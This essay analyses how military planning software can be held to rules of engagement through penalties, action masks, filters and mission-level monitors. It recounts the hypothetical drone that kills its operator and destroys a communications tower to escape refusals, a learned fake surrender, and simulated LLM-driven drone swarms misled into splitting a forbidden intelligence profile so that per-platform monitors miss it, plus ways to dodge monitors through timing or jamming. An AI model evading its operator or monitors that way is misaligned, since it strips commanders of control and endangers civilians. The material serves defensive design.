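With these payoffs, if more than one ambulance in six is fake, Red does best by firing on all of them, which kills the wounded in the real ones. Real soldiers may not shoot ambulances on such odds, but the calculation shows why enemies who trust each other's signals less will spare fewer people. *The Case for Attempted Perfidy* (Killam, 2023) describes punishment for feigning protected status as a way to keep fighters distinguishable from civilians.

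Designers could remove the incentive to misuse protective signs by programming Red, the simulated enemy, to ignore them. But Red would then be breaking the law, and plans that work against Red may be a poor guide to fighting an enemy that obeys it.

The battalion's empty trucks are a harder case, because the defenders might take them for an attacking force or for the relief convoy itself.

| What the defenders believe | What the battalion does | Likely classification |
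|---|---|---|
| An attack is forming on that bank | Takes the bridge after their reserve has moved | Lawful ruse |
| The relief convoy has arrived, so they must hold fire | Soldiers hidden in the trucks shoot them | Perfidy |
| The relief convoy has arrived, so they must hold fire | Soldiers hidden in the trucks take them prisoner | Prohibited by Article 37, but perhaps not in the US view |
| The relief convoy has arrived, so they must hold fire | Other soldiers attack the bridge from the far side | Disputable |

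The last row is disputable because the deception abuses the convoy's protection, but the soldiers who do the killing are not disguised. A lawyer would have to decide whether the deaths resulted from the false convoy or from an ordinary attack at the same time. The plan may also endanger the real convoy at dawn, when it meets defenders who have just seen a false one.

The trucks behave identically in the first and last rows. An officer or a program that sees only a list of movements cannot tell these versions apart. They also need to know why the planner expects the defenders to react as they do.

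When a trick comes from training, there may be no explanation of why it works. Suppose a Blue armoured vehicle learns to halt, stop firing and turn its gun away whenever Red is about to destroy it. Red's vehicles move on, and Blue shoots them from behind. If Red moves on because it ranks targets by threat and now rates the vehicle as a wreck, the trick is probably a lawful ruse, because a damaged tank has no special protection. If Red moves on because its programmers told it to spare crews that appear to be surrendering, Blue has learned to fake a surrender, even though its designers may never have given it an action called "surrender".

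Perfidy also requires intent on the part of a person. A commander who understands why the false surrender works and still orders it has the intent that Article 37 describes. If neither the commander nor the engineers understood the trick, the definition would be much harder to apply, even though the enemy soldiers would still have been killed.

### Eurisko's strange but legal fleets

It is easier to judge whether a tactic is allowed in a game whose referees can check every choice against written rules. In 1981 Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, used his program Eurisko to design a fleet for a tournament of the science-fiction game *Traveller*. Each entrant had a budget of a trillion imaginary credits. The abstract of Lenat's account, quoted in the forum thread *Rules and Game Conventions*, describes several hundred rules and constraints on the designs and a tournament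 of six single-elimination rounds.

Eurisko generated fleet designs and compared them by having them fight each other. *The infamous Eurisko fleet from 1981* says that its fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured missile ships built from hollowed-out asteroids. *Professor Lenat and EURISKO's Winning Fleet* quotes the writer K. Eric Drexler's account that the other contestants laughed at the fleet and then lost to it. Nobody connected with the program had played the game before the tournament, so players' habits had little influence on the designs.

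The fleet obeyed the rules, but the rules allowed things that would be impossible in a real ship. After the first year of tournaments, Housman (1982) drafted fixes in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*. Housman wrote that the winners were "rocks" armed with nuclear missiles, not the sleek warships many players had expected. The missiles were free and weightless, and a one-ton turret could fire three per turn forever. Some battles had gone on for more than 400 turns without a result.

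Housman's draft proposed giving each turret 30 missiles and requiring a ton for every 30 more. Some ships were statistically impossible to hit, so the draft gave attackers another chance whenever they rolled a 2 on the damage table, a 1-in-36 result on two dice. It also addressed the practice of buying single batteries of many weapons just to absorb damage, and it let players abandon crippled ships so that they no longer counted towards victory. Organisers had tried these changes in consolation rounds but had not officially adopted them when Housman wrote the draft.

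Drexler writes that the sponsors changed the rules for 1982 but does not identify which of Housman's proposals they used. Lenat returned with a new fleet and won again. The new rules excluded the first strange design, but the program had found another that was just as legal. Players in the Spinward Flow forum discussion reconstruct the second fleet as fast and unarmoured, almost the opposite of the first.

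Eurisko's success is good evidence that a fully permitted plan can surprise experienced players. It is weaker evidence about war, because the game's rules determined both what was physically possible, such as how many missiles fit in a turret, and what the organisers would allow. A fleet that relied on weightless missiles was legal in the tournament but was also an artefact of the simulator. In a battle, the law and the battalion's orders only limit which of the physically possible actions it may take.

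### Gamebreaker

DARPA later paid researchers to look for unfair advantages in games. Its Gamebreaker program began in May 2020 with nine teams, each of which would try its methods on two games, according to DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020). The solicitation, *Gamebreaker*, limited each award to $1 million over 18 months. DARPA defines a game as balanced if players of equal skill each win about half the time. Military planners want to find what destroys this balance, which game companies try to preserve because it makes games more fun.

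Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* (2020) describes the goal of a DARPA program as playing as unfairly as possible within the game's rules. Northrop Grumman, which worked with a detailed naval and air combat game, was looking for "broken states", situations in which one player gains an unexpected advantage. But DARPA also wanted teams to change the rules. In its solicitation, it asked them to predict the effect of introducing a new weapon, capability or rule. DARPA gave this as the program's main motivation, since other projects already searched for good tactics in a fixed game.

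The published results mostly concern changes of this second sort. In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021) studied a small battle between Marines and creatures called Roaches in the computer game StarCraft II. They varied the health and attack strength of both sides by up to 50 percent, ran 6,010 games, and fitted a model to predict how each battle would develop. Marine attack strength had by far the largest effect. Human players already knew this, and many upgraded Marine attack strength early.

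They then used the model to find settings that would equalise the two sides' health during the battle, rather than their chances of winning. Reducing the Marines' attack from 7 to 4.39 and the Roaches' from 21 to 17.23 cut the Marines' wins from ten games in ten to two in ten. The survivors finished with far less health, and games lasted 65 steps instead of 14.5. Existing AI players controlled both sides throughout, so the researchers found which numbers mattered but did not search for a new tactic.

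In *Understanding Game Balance in Mosaic Warfare with Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, DeLaurentis, Raz and colleagues (2020) at Purdue University studied microRTS, a simple strategy game in which players gather resources and build armies. They trained a neural network to predict the winner from the current state of the game. They then used a method based on Shapley values, a way of dividing credit among the members of a team, to estimate how much each feature contributed to the prediction. The important features included the horizontal position of the first player's units and the number and health of the second player's units.

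DeLaurentis, Panchal and colleagues (2021), in *Toward automated game balance*, proposed two experiments to test this: moving the first player's units towards the enemy base, and taking health away from the enemy's units. They report that their framework could efficiently identify the causes of an imbalance and adjust the game to correct it. The two experiments are very different for a military planner, because a player can move units within the rules, but only the game's designers can take away the enemy's health directly.

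## Turning rules of engagement into limits on what software may choose

Eurisko could enter only fleets that the referees would accept, so none of its designs broke the tournament's rules, however odd they looked. An armed force can try to reason about its planning software in the same way:

1. In each situation, the rules mark off a set of permitted actions.
2. The software can choose only from that set.
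3. The software perceives the situation correctly.
4. A plan made up of permitted actions is itself permitted.
5. Therefore every plan the software produces is permitted, including any that surprises the commander.

Let s be the situation and A(s) the action space. The authorised action space, P(s), is the part of A(s) that the law, the rules of engagement and current orders all allow. Under the second premise, the software gives every action outside P(s) a probability of zero. If it also identifies s correctly, every step of its plan is in P(s), and by the fourth premise the whole plan is authorised too.

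If all four premises are true, the conclusion must be true. None of them involves surprise, so people can know that a plan is permitted without predicting or even understanding it, though the plan may still be bad. The last two premises can fail, for instance when a sensor misidentifies an ambulance as a troop carrier or when permitted steps add up to a forbidden result. The first two are easier to defend, but they depend on how designers write down the rules and what they connect the software to.

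### From written rules to a set of actions

To a soldier in the field, rules of engagement are a collection of "shall", "shall not" and "may", according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. All three can be expressed as a set of permitted actions: "shall not" removes an action, "may" leaves it in, and "shall" removes the alternatives. If soldiers must warn a driver before firing at a car, firing is outside the set until they have given the warning. The description of the situation therefore has to include some history, such as whether anyone has warned the driver.

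Just Security compares the rules to a Russian nesting doll, because each commander's version has to fit inside the version from the level above. Mark Martins, a retired brigadier general and military lawyer, counted as many as nine levels below the US standing rules. The permitted set is the overlap of what every level allows:

P(s) = L(s) ∩ R₁(s) ∩ R₂(s) ∩ … ∩ Rₙ(s)

Here L(s) contains the actions that the law allows, and each R contains the actions that one level of command allows. Adding a level can shrink the overlap of these sets but never enlarge it. A higher level can grant more authority by widening its own set, but no level can widen L(s).

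Terms like "hostile intent" make the edge of P(s) uncertain, because two careful officers can disagree about the same driver. Designers can leave out the disputed actions, since the argument holds for any set that lies wholly inside P(s). They can also make an action depend on something the software can look up, such as a record that a named officer has declared the driver hostile, which leaves the judgement to the officer.

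This caution rules out some options that Blue is permitted to use, and it takes time. These drawbacks are most serious in self-defence, where waiting for an officer's answer could get people killed.

The action list must also include the details that the rules depend on. If the software's action is "fire at grid square 412", it can't apply a rule about hospitals until someone adds a map of hospitals. The empty trucks at the river are a harder case, because a list of movements doesn't include what the planner wants the defenders to believe.

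The same written rules can also produce two different sets of permitted actions, because the restrictive approach excludes any action the rules don't mention, while the US approach abroad includes it. Because the detailed rules are classified, a contractor may have to train the software first and let the armed force add the real limits later.

### Limiting the choices

The second premise concerns only what the software can output, not what it has learned to prefer. A planner that picks a move from a numbered list can return only a number on that list, even if nobody can interpret the network that makes the choice.

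A language model is harder to limit because its basic action is to write the next piece of text, and no list of banned words would catch every way of ordering a company across a border. Designers can instead make the model fill in a form with the unit, task, place, time and weapon, and have a simple program reject any form that falls outside P(s). If the model can also send messages, run code or operate other systems, each of those actions needs its own limit.

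*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation's own controls may determine which resources an agent can reach, but not the authority under which it acts. A planner's login may give access to the jamming system even though no commander has authority to jam. If designers build the permitted set from what the login can reach, the first premise is false even though the second holds.

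### A game with one forbidden plan

In an invented version of the river crossing, Blue has four plans and Red has two replies. The payoffs are Blue's, and the game is zero-sum.

| Blue's plan | Red sends its reserve upstream | Red keeps its reserve at the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| X: advance slowly behind artillery, as the manual recommends | 2 | 2 |
| Y: rush the bridge with everything | 6 | 0 |
| W: send everyone across upstream | 0 | 6 |
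| Z: go round through a neighbouring country | 5 | 5 |

The rules of engagement forbid Blue from entering the neighbouring country. Software that doesn't account for this will choose Z every time, because Z guarantees 5 and no other plan or mixture of plans guarantees as much.

Without Z, Blue does best with a mixed strategy, as in the two-port game. If it plays Y and W at even odds, it expects 3 whatever Red does. A staff that compares the worst case of each option would choose X instead, because X guarantees 2 while Y and W guarantee nothing. But X yields less than the mixture against both of Red's replies, so it has no place in the best plan.

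The rule lowers Blue's score from 5 points to 3 and makes the software's recommendation stranger. Without the rule, the software would propose the same detour every night. Under it, the software proposes a coin toss between two plans that look reckless compared with the customary one. Both plans and the coin toss are permitted.

The commander may still have a good reason to refuse. The mixture yields 6 or 0 with equal probability, and a commander who must avoid total failure might prefer the certain 2. In that case the payoffs are wrong, since they should already reflect how bad a failure would be.

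### Penalties in the reward

The simplest way to impose a rule is to subtract points for breaking it. If r(s, a) is the ordinary reward for action a in situation s, the software trains on

r′(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · 1[a ∉ P(s)],

where λ is the penalty and the last term is 1 for a forbidden action and 0 for a permitted one. In the example, a penalty of 1 leaves Z worth 4, which still beats the mixture's 3. Any penalty below 2 leaves Z the best choice, and any penalty above 2 makes it worse than the mixture. The designer has to know what the rule costs before setting the penalty, and in a real operation that cost changes from one situation to the next.

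In theory, a large enough penalty keeps software from choosing forbidden actions. *VAM* (2026) trains a language model to play chess and ends the attempt with a fixed penalty whenever the model picks a move outside an allowed list. As the penalty grows without limit, the best policy gives such moves zero probability. But training only approximates the best policy, so the model may still pick a disallowed move in situations that seldom came up in training.

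Penalties also make learning harder. *Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calls it "fundamentally flawed" to treat permission and reward as the same kind of signal, because permission is certain and reward is noisy. For example, suppose a mission's score has a standard deviation of 50 points between runs, and the penalty is 5 points. Even an average over 400 runs has a standard error of 2.5 points, half the size of the penalty, whereas looking up the rule once would show whether the action is permitted.

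*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes a further problem with training in which the software can still try invalid actions. A network uses many of the same internal features in different situations, so learning to avoid an action where it is invalid can also suppress it where it is valid, particularly in situations the software has not yet visited. This is a serious drawback for rules of engagement, which often forbid an action in one place and permit it in another. For example, a planner that learns not to jam near a hospital may never discover that jamming helps at the ford.

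### The rogue drone

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, then the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a London conference about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. A human operator could forbid a strike. In his account, the drone killed the operator because the operator's orders prevented it from earning points. After its trainers penalized killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that carried those orders.

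The story spread around the world. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, that the story was a thought experiment, and that the Air Force had never run such a simulation. The story is not evidence of how any real drone behaves, but it illustrates what can happen when designers add penalties one at a time.

Suppose the drone earns 10 points per site and the operator refuses three sites out of ten. The drone loses 30 points to the refusals, so it scores higher by killing the operator if the penalty for doing so is less than 30. If the trainers set a larger penalty, the drone can still recover the 30 points by destroying the communications tower, which carries no penalty. If they penalise that too, it might jam its own receiver instead. Penalties fail if the designers miss even one way round the operator that the software can find.

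A better approach starts with what the drone may do. If it can fire only at a missile site that the operator has approved, it can't fire at the operator or the tower. It also gains nothing by cutting the link to the operator, because it can't fire without approval. This works only if the software never treats the operator's silence as approval.

### Caps on expected violations

Designers can instead keep violations out of the score and limit how many the software may commit on average. If N is the number of forbidden actions in a mission, the software looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

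E[N] ≤ d.

This spares the designer from guessing how much payoff is lost by obeying the rule. But a limit on an average permits rare violations, and if breaking the rule raises the expected payoff, the software will break it as often as the limit allows. In the river game, let Blue play Z with probability p and otherwise toss a coin between Y and W. Its expected payoff is 5p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 2p, which rises with p. If p is capped at 0.01, Blue does best by setting p to 0.01. Over a thousand missions, it would then enter the neighbouring country and meet border guards about ten times.

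The average also does not show how violations are spread across missions. A policy that breaks a rule 100 times in one mission and never in the other 9,999 still meets the cap of 0.01 violations per mission.

Capping the average number of violations at zero would in principle rule out every violation, since a count can't be negative. But the training software estimates that average from a limited number of runs. Even a thousand runs without a violation are compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence, with a true rate as high as about 3 in 1,000. Caps are therefore poorly suited to flat prohibitions, though they suit things that nobody can reduce to zero, such as navigation errors near an unmarked border.

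### Action masks

An action mask removes forbidden actions before the software chooses. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the learned policy would give action a, and let m(a, s) be 1 if the action is permitted and 0 if not. The masked policy is

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) m(a, s) / Σ_b π(b | s) m(b, s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If the unmasked policy gives Z 50 percent, Y 30 percent and W 20 percent, the mask removes Z and scales the others up to 60 and 40 percent. The formula breaks down if the mask removes everything, because it then divides by zero. Designers usually need an action that is always available, such as waiting, and must check that the rules really do always permit it.

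In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) attach a logical precondition to every action and set m to 1 only where it holds. For a warning shot, the precondition might be that the authorities have activated the rule and that the unit is near an element the rule names. Their program infers the most likely description of the facts from raw data, such as a picture of a Sudoku grid, and checks the preconditions against that description. It greatly reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, as one would expect when the mask relies on an inferred description.

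In practice, a mask is a few lines of code. *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses one in software that defends a simulated ship's control systems against a cyber-attack. At every step, a program reads the state of the ship and writes a list of ones and zeros marking which actions are valid. The network gives each action a raw score, and the mask adds a very large negative number to the scores of the invalid actions before the software turns the scores into probabilities.

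Adding −10 divides an action's odds by about 22,000, which makes it rare but still possible. The number must be far enough below zero that the computer rounds the probability to exactly zero. Otherwise, the second premise is only nearly true.

### Separate filters

A filter lets the software choose freely and then checks the result. If the chosen action a is in P(s), the filter passes it on. If not, it substitutes a permitted backup, b(s):

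f(a, s) = a if a ∈ P(s), and b(s) otherwise.

The filter can be a short program that engineers inspect line by line, and it works on software whose internals they can't change. Runtime monitors already in use serve a similar purpose.

Filtering can weaken a plan because the software may have built it around the step that the filter removes. In the river game, software trained without limits always picks Z. If the filter substitutes X, Blue gets 2, one point less than it could have had. If the filter always substitutes Y, Red will learn to keep its reserve at the bridge and Blue will get nothing.

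| Limit on Blue | What Blue does | Guaranteed average | How often Blue uses Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Z | 5 | Always |
| Penalty of 1 | Z | 4 after the penalty | Always |
| Penalty of 3 | Y or W at even odds | 3 | Never, if training succeeds |
| Cap of 0.01 | Z in 1 percent of missions, otherwise Y or W at even odds | 3.02 | 1 mission in 100 |
| Mask in training and use | Y or W at even odds | 3 | Never |
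| Filter added after training, with X as backup | X | 2 | Never |

Only the mask and the filter make the second premise true by construction, and they work well together. Training with the mask lets the software learn good plans that respect the rules, and an independent filter can catch a forbidden action if the mask has a fault.

### What masks do to learning

Masks often help software learn because it spends less time trying useless actions. In the hardest version of the ship problem, Wilson and colleagues found that masking raised the average reward from −2.791 to −0.743 and cut the training needed from 2.5 million steps to under 1 million. A handwritten defender scored −1.895. However, the masked actions were mostly pointless, and Wilson and colleagues leave masks for safety-critical limits to future work.

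A mask can also ration a limited permission. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) includes a problem in which the law limits how many times the software may choose the action "off". The mask permits "off" only when forecast consumption exceeds a threshold. Software without a mask failed to learn an effective policy at any level of forecasting error. The threshold reflected the designers' own judgment about when to use "off", and it was stricter than the law required.

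Masks can also lower performance. In *Auditability Is Not One Property*, Liu (2026) trained eight networks to balance a pole on a moving cart, a standard beginner's problem with a top score of 500, and then trained eight more with masks. Three networks did better with the mask and five did worse. The four that had reached 500 without a mask scored between 96 and 403 with one.

Liu identifies two causes. The first is that the training method learns from the logarithm of the probability of each chosen action. When the mask leaves only one action, that probability is 1 and its logarithm is zero, so the network learns nothing from that step. The mask left only one action on 37 to 74 percent of training steps. The second cause is that the evidence for the rules was circular. Liu's rules came from the network's earlier behaviour, and the program updated them from actions that the mask had forced.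 On average, 68 percent of the evidence for the final rules came from the mask, and the program never withdrew a rule.

Rules of engagement come from outside the software, so the circular problem shouldn't arise. Loss of learning can still occur, but it does little harm where the rules truly leave only one option, because there is nothing to decide. Liu's masks did harm because they needlessly removed good actions. An overcautious reading of the rules would also remove good actions from a military planner's options.

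The study also has some evidence on filters. During testing, a rule still replaced the network's choice whenever it applied. With these replacements, the masked networks averaged 271.6, compared with 225.1 without them and 327.0 for the networks that had trained freely. The effect varied widely, as replacement helped five of the networks but cut another's result from 486.4 to 96.1.

The mask has to stay on for as long as the software is in use, because masked training does not teach the network to avoid forbidden actions. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* cites a 2020 proof by Huang and Ontañón that masking leaves the learning signal unbiased, so training still improves the masked policy. But the network gets no direct feedback on the actions the mask blocks, and it may well choose one of them if the mask fails in the field.

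### When the rules change during a mission

Suppose Blue trained with Z available, and higher command then closes the border. Adding Z to the mask immediately keeps Blue within the rules, but the probabilities of the other options may be little more than leftovers from training. If the old policy gave Z 99 percent and split the last 1 percent among X, Y and W in the ratio 6 to 3 to 1, the masked policy plays them 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. Against a reserve that stays at the bridge, its expected value is 0.6 × 2 + 0.1 × 6 = 1.8, which is less than Blue would get by following the manual.

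When a rule is loosened, the mask allows the new action immediately, but the software has never trained on it and has no sound basis for rating it.

Designers can prepare for both by changing the mask during training. *VAM* includes the mask in what the software observes and sets a separate rule for how the mask changes from one step to the next. A planner trained under hundreds of different masks can react to a closed border as it would to a destroyed bridge.

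Changing the mask creates its own risk, because the change may depend on what the software does. A planner that scores higher when it is allowed to shoot could learn to provoke a hostile act, perhaps by driving a patrol back and forth just outside a checkpoint. Designers should check for plans whose main effect is to gain permission for an action the mask had blocked.

The new rules also have to reach the software. Blycha and colleagues propose a system that checks each act against the law in force at that moment, and they list empirical validation as an open question. If the enemy jams a drone's link, the drone can check its acts only against the last rules it received. It could treat every permission as expiring after a set time and then fall back on the narrowest set of rules, but that would give the enemy another reason to jam it.

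### Changes in US rules since 2025

These are practical concerns for US forces, whose permissions have changed several times in two years. The changes came in the directives and authorities above and around the 2005 standing rules of engagement, which have stayed the same. *Hegseth’s 'Stupid Rules of Engagement' Line and What ROE Actually Do* (2026) still describes the standing rules as the backbone, which commanders tailor to the mission, the place and the threat.

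Early in 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that eased limits on air strikes and commando raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* reports that the directive gave commanders more freedom to decide whom to target and relaxed Washington's control. US Africa Command received it, but officials did not make clear whether other commands had. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) cites more than a dozen current and former national security personnel who say that lethal force can be authorised at a lower level and against broader categories of target.

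In January 2026 a Pentagon task force announced wider powers for base commanders to act against drones inside the United States, including authority beyond a base's fence line, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026).

A programmer could quickly enter each of these changes in a mask. Lowering the level of authorisation means changing the officer named in a precondition, broadening the categories means adding to a list of targets, and changing the fence line means editing a boundary on a map. Retraining the planner to use the new freedom well would take much longer.

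Other statements contain nothing a programmer could enter as a limit. In September 2025 Hegseth promised to replace "politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement" with "just common sense, maximum lethality and authority for warfighters", as Just Security quotes the speech. At a news conference on the Iran war on 2 March 2026, he promised "No stupid rules of engagement", according to Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026). Common sense does not define a set of actions, so the more a force relies on it, the less the first premise applies. Human Rights Watch replied in *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) that the rules must always accord with the laws of war, so L(s) stays in the formula above even if every R is removed.

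Some changes affected the information that the rules depend on. A mask that forbids attacks on schools does not protect a school that the database lists as a barracks. Hegseth cut a programme that stationed staff in the regional commands to study where civilians were and how to avoid harming them. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* reports that every commander he polled had opposed cutting it, and that Central Command warned of "an increased risk of target misidentification". The Pentagon may now partly revive the programme.

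In April 2026 the Pentagon also revised its targeting doctrine, which now foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, carrying a Bloomberg report, also reports that a Pentagon official said a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. As long as a person has to start each action, that person is a final check on what the software chooses. If the software starts actions and a person only watches, the mask and any automatic filter have to stop a forbidden action before the person can react.

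### When the enemy knows the rules

An enemy can learn Blue's limits from a leak, a press conference or Blue's own conduct. For example, if Red expected Blue to use Z in half the operations where it could, the chance of ten such operations in a row without Z would be 1 in 1,024, so Red would have reason to suspect that Z was off limits.

In the river game, Blue may benefit if Red doesn't know that the border is closed to Blue. A Red commander who thinks Z is open expects to lose 5 anyway, and could send the reserve upstream five times in six without expecting to do worse. Rushing the bridge would then gain Blue 5 on average without going near the border. Once Red knows about the closure, it will split its replies evenly and hold Blue to 3. But tossing a coin between Y and W gives Blue an average of 3 whether or not Red knows, so this choice doesn't depend on keeping Blue's rules secret.

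Red can also rearrange its forces. Suppose Red had kept a company on the border in case Blue came that way. It can now move that company to the river, which cuts the payoff of a successful Y or W from 6 to 4. The even mixture is then worth 2, no better than X, and the rule lowers Blue's expected payoff by 3 points instead of 2.

Self-play can reveal much of this disadvantage before a battle, provided that Blue's mask is on during training. Each new Red policy then practises against a Blue that never crosses the border, and will stop guarding it if that helps Red. Self-play doesn't test a filter that engineers add after training, because Red has practised against a Blue without it.

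If designers also hold the simulated Red to the law, it will never park a rocket launcher beside a hospital to exploit Blue's restraint, as a real enemy might. They can instead train Blue against some opponents that obey the law and some that break it, while applying Blue's own mask against both.

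## When permitted actions still lead to a forbidden result

A mask works well for the closed border in the river game because a single step is enough to break the rule and the software can look up where the border is. Many rules lack one or both of these features. A plan as a whole can break a limit even when each step stays within it, and the software can pick an action that would be permitted in the situation on record but not in the real one. Restricting a planner to authorised actions therefore does not guarantee that its plans are authorised.

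### Limits on a whole force

Four drones watch the river for the battalion. The orders limit each drone to 300 kilobytes of radio traffic and the whole mission to 1,000, to make the drones harder to locate. Each drone sends 280 kilobytes. A runtime monitor on each drone compares that drone's traffic with the 300-kilobyte limit and detects no violation. Together, the drones have sent 1,120 kilobytes, 120 over the mission's limit.

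If the drones send in turn, the total reaches 840 after three, and the fourth drone breaks the cap by doing exactly what the others did. The repair is to make the running total part of the situation. When the force has already sent B kilobytes, the next drone may send at most

min(300, 1,000 − B),

which gives the fourth drone 160. A message of 280 is then outside its authorised action space, and an ordinary mask can remove it.

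This works only while the drones can exchange updates, and two drones that transmit at the same moment may both use the same remaining allowance. Fixed shares avoid the problem. If each drone may send 250 kilobytes, the four can't exceed 1,000 even with no contact. But a drone with nothing to send wastes its share while another runs short.

Some limits also require the software to look ahead. Suppose the orders demand a 200-kilobyte picture of the bridge at dawn. After three drones have sent 840 kilobytes, nobody has broken a rule, yet the force must now break either the cap or the order to send the picture. To avoid such traps, a planner can take only those authorised actions after which every situation that could follow is safe. A situation at the end of the mission is safe if nobody has broken a rule. An earlier situation is safe if P(s), the authorised action space there, contains at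 least one such action. In a small game, a program can find all the safe situations by working backwards from the end, but in a battle simulation it can test only a sample of what might follow.

### Four permitted pieces of a prohibited package

A sum is easy to check once someone thinks to check it, but rules about information are harder because several harmless facts can add up to a sensitive one. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance for LLM-Assisted ISR Swarms over a Verification-Aware Fabric* (Kekatos, Ioannou and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated reconnaissance mission with this problem. Three drones and a ground vehicle had to watch two sectors. Their orders forbade them to build or send a complete intelligence profile of a protected site without command approval. A language model on each platform turned the orders into actions, and conventional software did the flying and driving.

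During the mission, an adversary misled the planners, and they divided the forbidden profile among the platforms. One drone collected the site's coordinates, another photographed it, the third recorded details of its communications, and the ground vehicle mapped the access routes. The orders allowed each action on its own.

Each platform had a monitor that checked, for example, whether the platform used an authorised sensor and stayed within its own transmission limit. A squad-level monitor combined reports from neighbouring platforms, and a mission-level monitor combined all the reports. The mission-level rule for the profile raised an alarm if any mix of platforms collected all four kinds of information about the site within a set period without approval from command. Two more mission-level rules covered the swarm's total radio emissions and entry into a sensitive zone without prior approval.

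The misled swarm broke all three mission-level rules. The platform monitors missed all three violations, but the mission-level monitor detected them and identified the platforms involved.

That score was close to guaranteed because Kekatos and colleagues had written a rule for each violation. They acknowledge that this design ensures detection once the reports arrive. Their test for false alarms is more informative. The monitor raised no alarms during seven legitimate missions that resembled violations, including one that collected three of the four pieces and another that collected all four with approval.

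The alarm also came too late, because it sounded on the report that completed the profile, when the swarm already had what its orders forbade. Applying the same rule one step earlier would prevent the violation. Once the force holds three pieces, the mask would remove the fourth from every platform's list. If the platforms can't share records, the force could instead forbid one of the four pieces outright, but it would then have to do without that piece even on missions where it would be harmless.

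*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that prevention works on a live system. In its tests, a language-model agent doing office-style tasks went beyond what its user had consented to overall in 22 of 60 runs, although each step passed its own check. A guard that checked only whether each action fitted the user's task made no measurable difference, but one that tracked the combination of actions eliminated the violations.

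The period a monitor covers also matters. If an adversary spaces the four pieces S hours apart, collecting them takes 3S hours, and a monitor that covers a shorter period never includes all four at once. The simulated monitor covered the whole mission, so an adversary would have had to spread the collection over several missions to evade it.

Checking platforms two at a time can also miss violations. In another of the simulated missions, three drones each had permission to enter a zone, but together they exceeded the number allowed there. If the limit is two, a check of each pair would find no violation. Similarly, *Global Coherence* (2026) proves that a team of software agents can pass every pairwise check and still be inconsistent as a whole.

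### Lost messages and the verdict "unknown"

A mission-level check depends on reports, which an enemy can jam. Kekatos and colleagues repeated the mission with one report missing, and again with all of one drone's reports jammed. They compared the platform monitors with two versions of the central check: a simpler one that treated the reports it received as complete, and one that could return "unknown".

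| Check | All reports arrive | One report lost | One drone jammed | False all-clears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform monitors only | 0 of 3 found | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 9 |
| Simple central monitor | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 |
| Central monitor with "unknown" | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3, 1 unknown | 1 of 3, 2 unknown | 0 |

The report about the pictures was missing, so the swarm seemed to hold three pieces of the profile. That is allowed, so the simple monitor cleared the mission. Jamming a drone hid both its piece of the profile and its radio emissions, so the swarm also appeared to be within its emissions budget.

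The better monitor used two signals to detect missing information. Reports carried serial numbers, so a gap in the numbers revealed a lost report, and a clock away from the platforms ticked once a second, which exposed any platform that had gone silent. When the researchers removed the gap check, the monitor again missed the violation after a lost report, and without the clock it missed two violations under jamming. This is good evidence that the signals, rather than a quirk of the scenario, prevented the false all-clears.

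If the monitor has a record of four pieces, its finding of "violation" stands even when other reports are missing, because those reports could not lower the count. A finding of "no violation" becomes "unknown" unless the evidence is complete. An apparent violation should also be "unknown" if a missing approval could have made the act permissible. For example, if the commander's permission to enter the zone was lost, the record would show an entry without permission.

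The monitor flags a platform as silent after a set period of silence, which can be tuned. With a two-second limit, it wrongly flagged a platform about three times per mission. With a five-second limit, it did so about once every two missions. A ten-second limit eliminated the false flags, but the monitor then took about nine seconds to detect real jamming.

Commanders also have to decide what the force should do when the verdict is "unknown". Stopping every time would let the enemy halt the force with a jammer, while always continuing would make the verdict pointless. Fixed shares help because they set what each platform may still do when it has no communications.

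### Correct rules and wrong facts

A filter checks an action against a description of the world, which may come from a sensor, a database or an officer's report. If s is the real situation and ŝ the recorded one, the filter tests whether the action is in P(ŝ), but the argument about authorised plans holds only if the action is in P(s). If the record is wrong, a filter that works perfectly can still pass a forbidden action.

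*Global Coherence* states the limit exactly: if two situations look the same and need different actions, no policy that acts on that view can be right in both. A cautious planner can still avoid some mistakes. Let S be the set of all situations consistent with the evidence. The planner then allows only actions that are permitted in every one of them:

P(S) = ⋂ P(s), taken over every s in S.

If the evidence can't settle whether a building is a barracks or a school, the planner can't choose to attack it, because attacking a school is forbidden. It can still choose to watch the building. Whatever the planner chooses is permitted as long as the real situation is in S, the set of possible situations it considers. But there may be no useful action that is permitted in every situation in S, and the method fails if the record is wrong and gives no reason for doubt.

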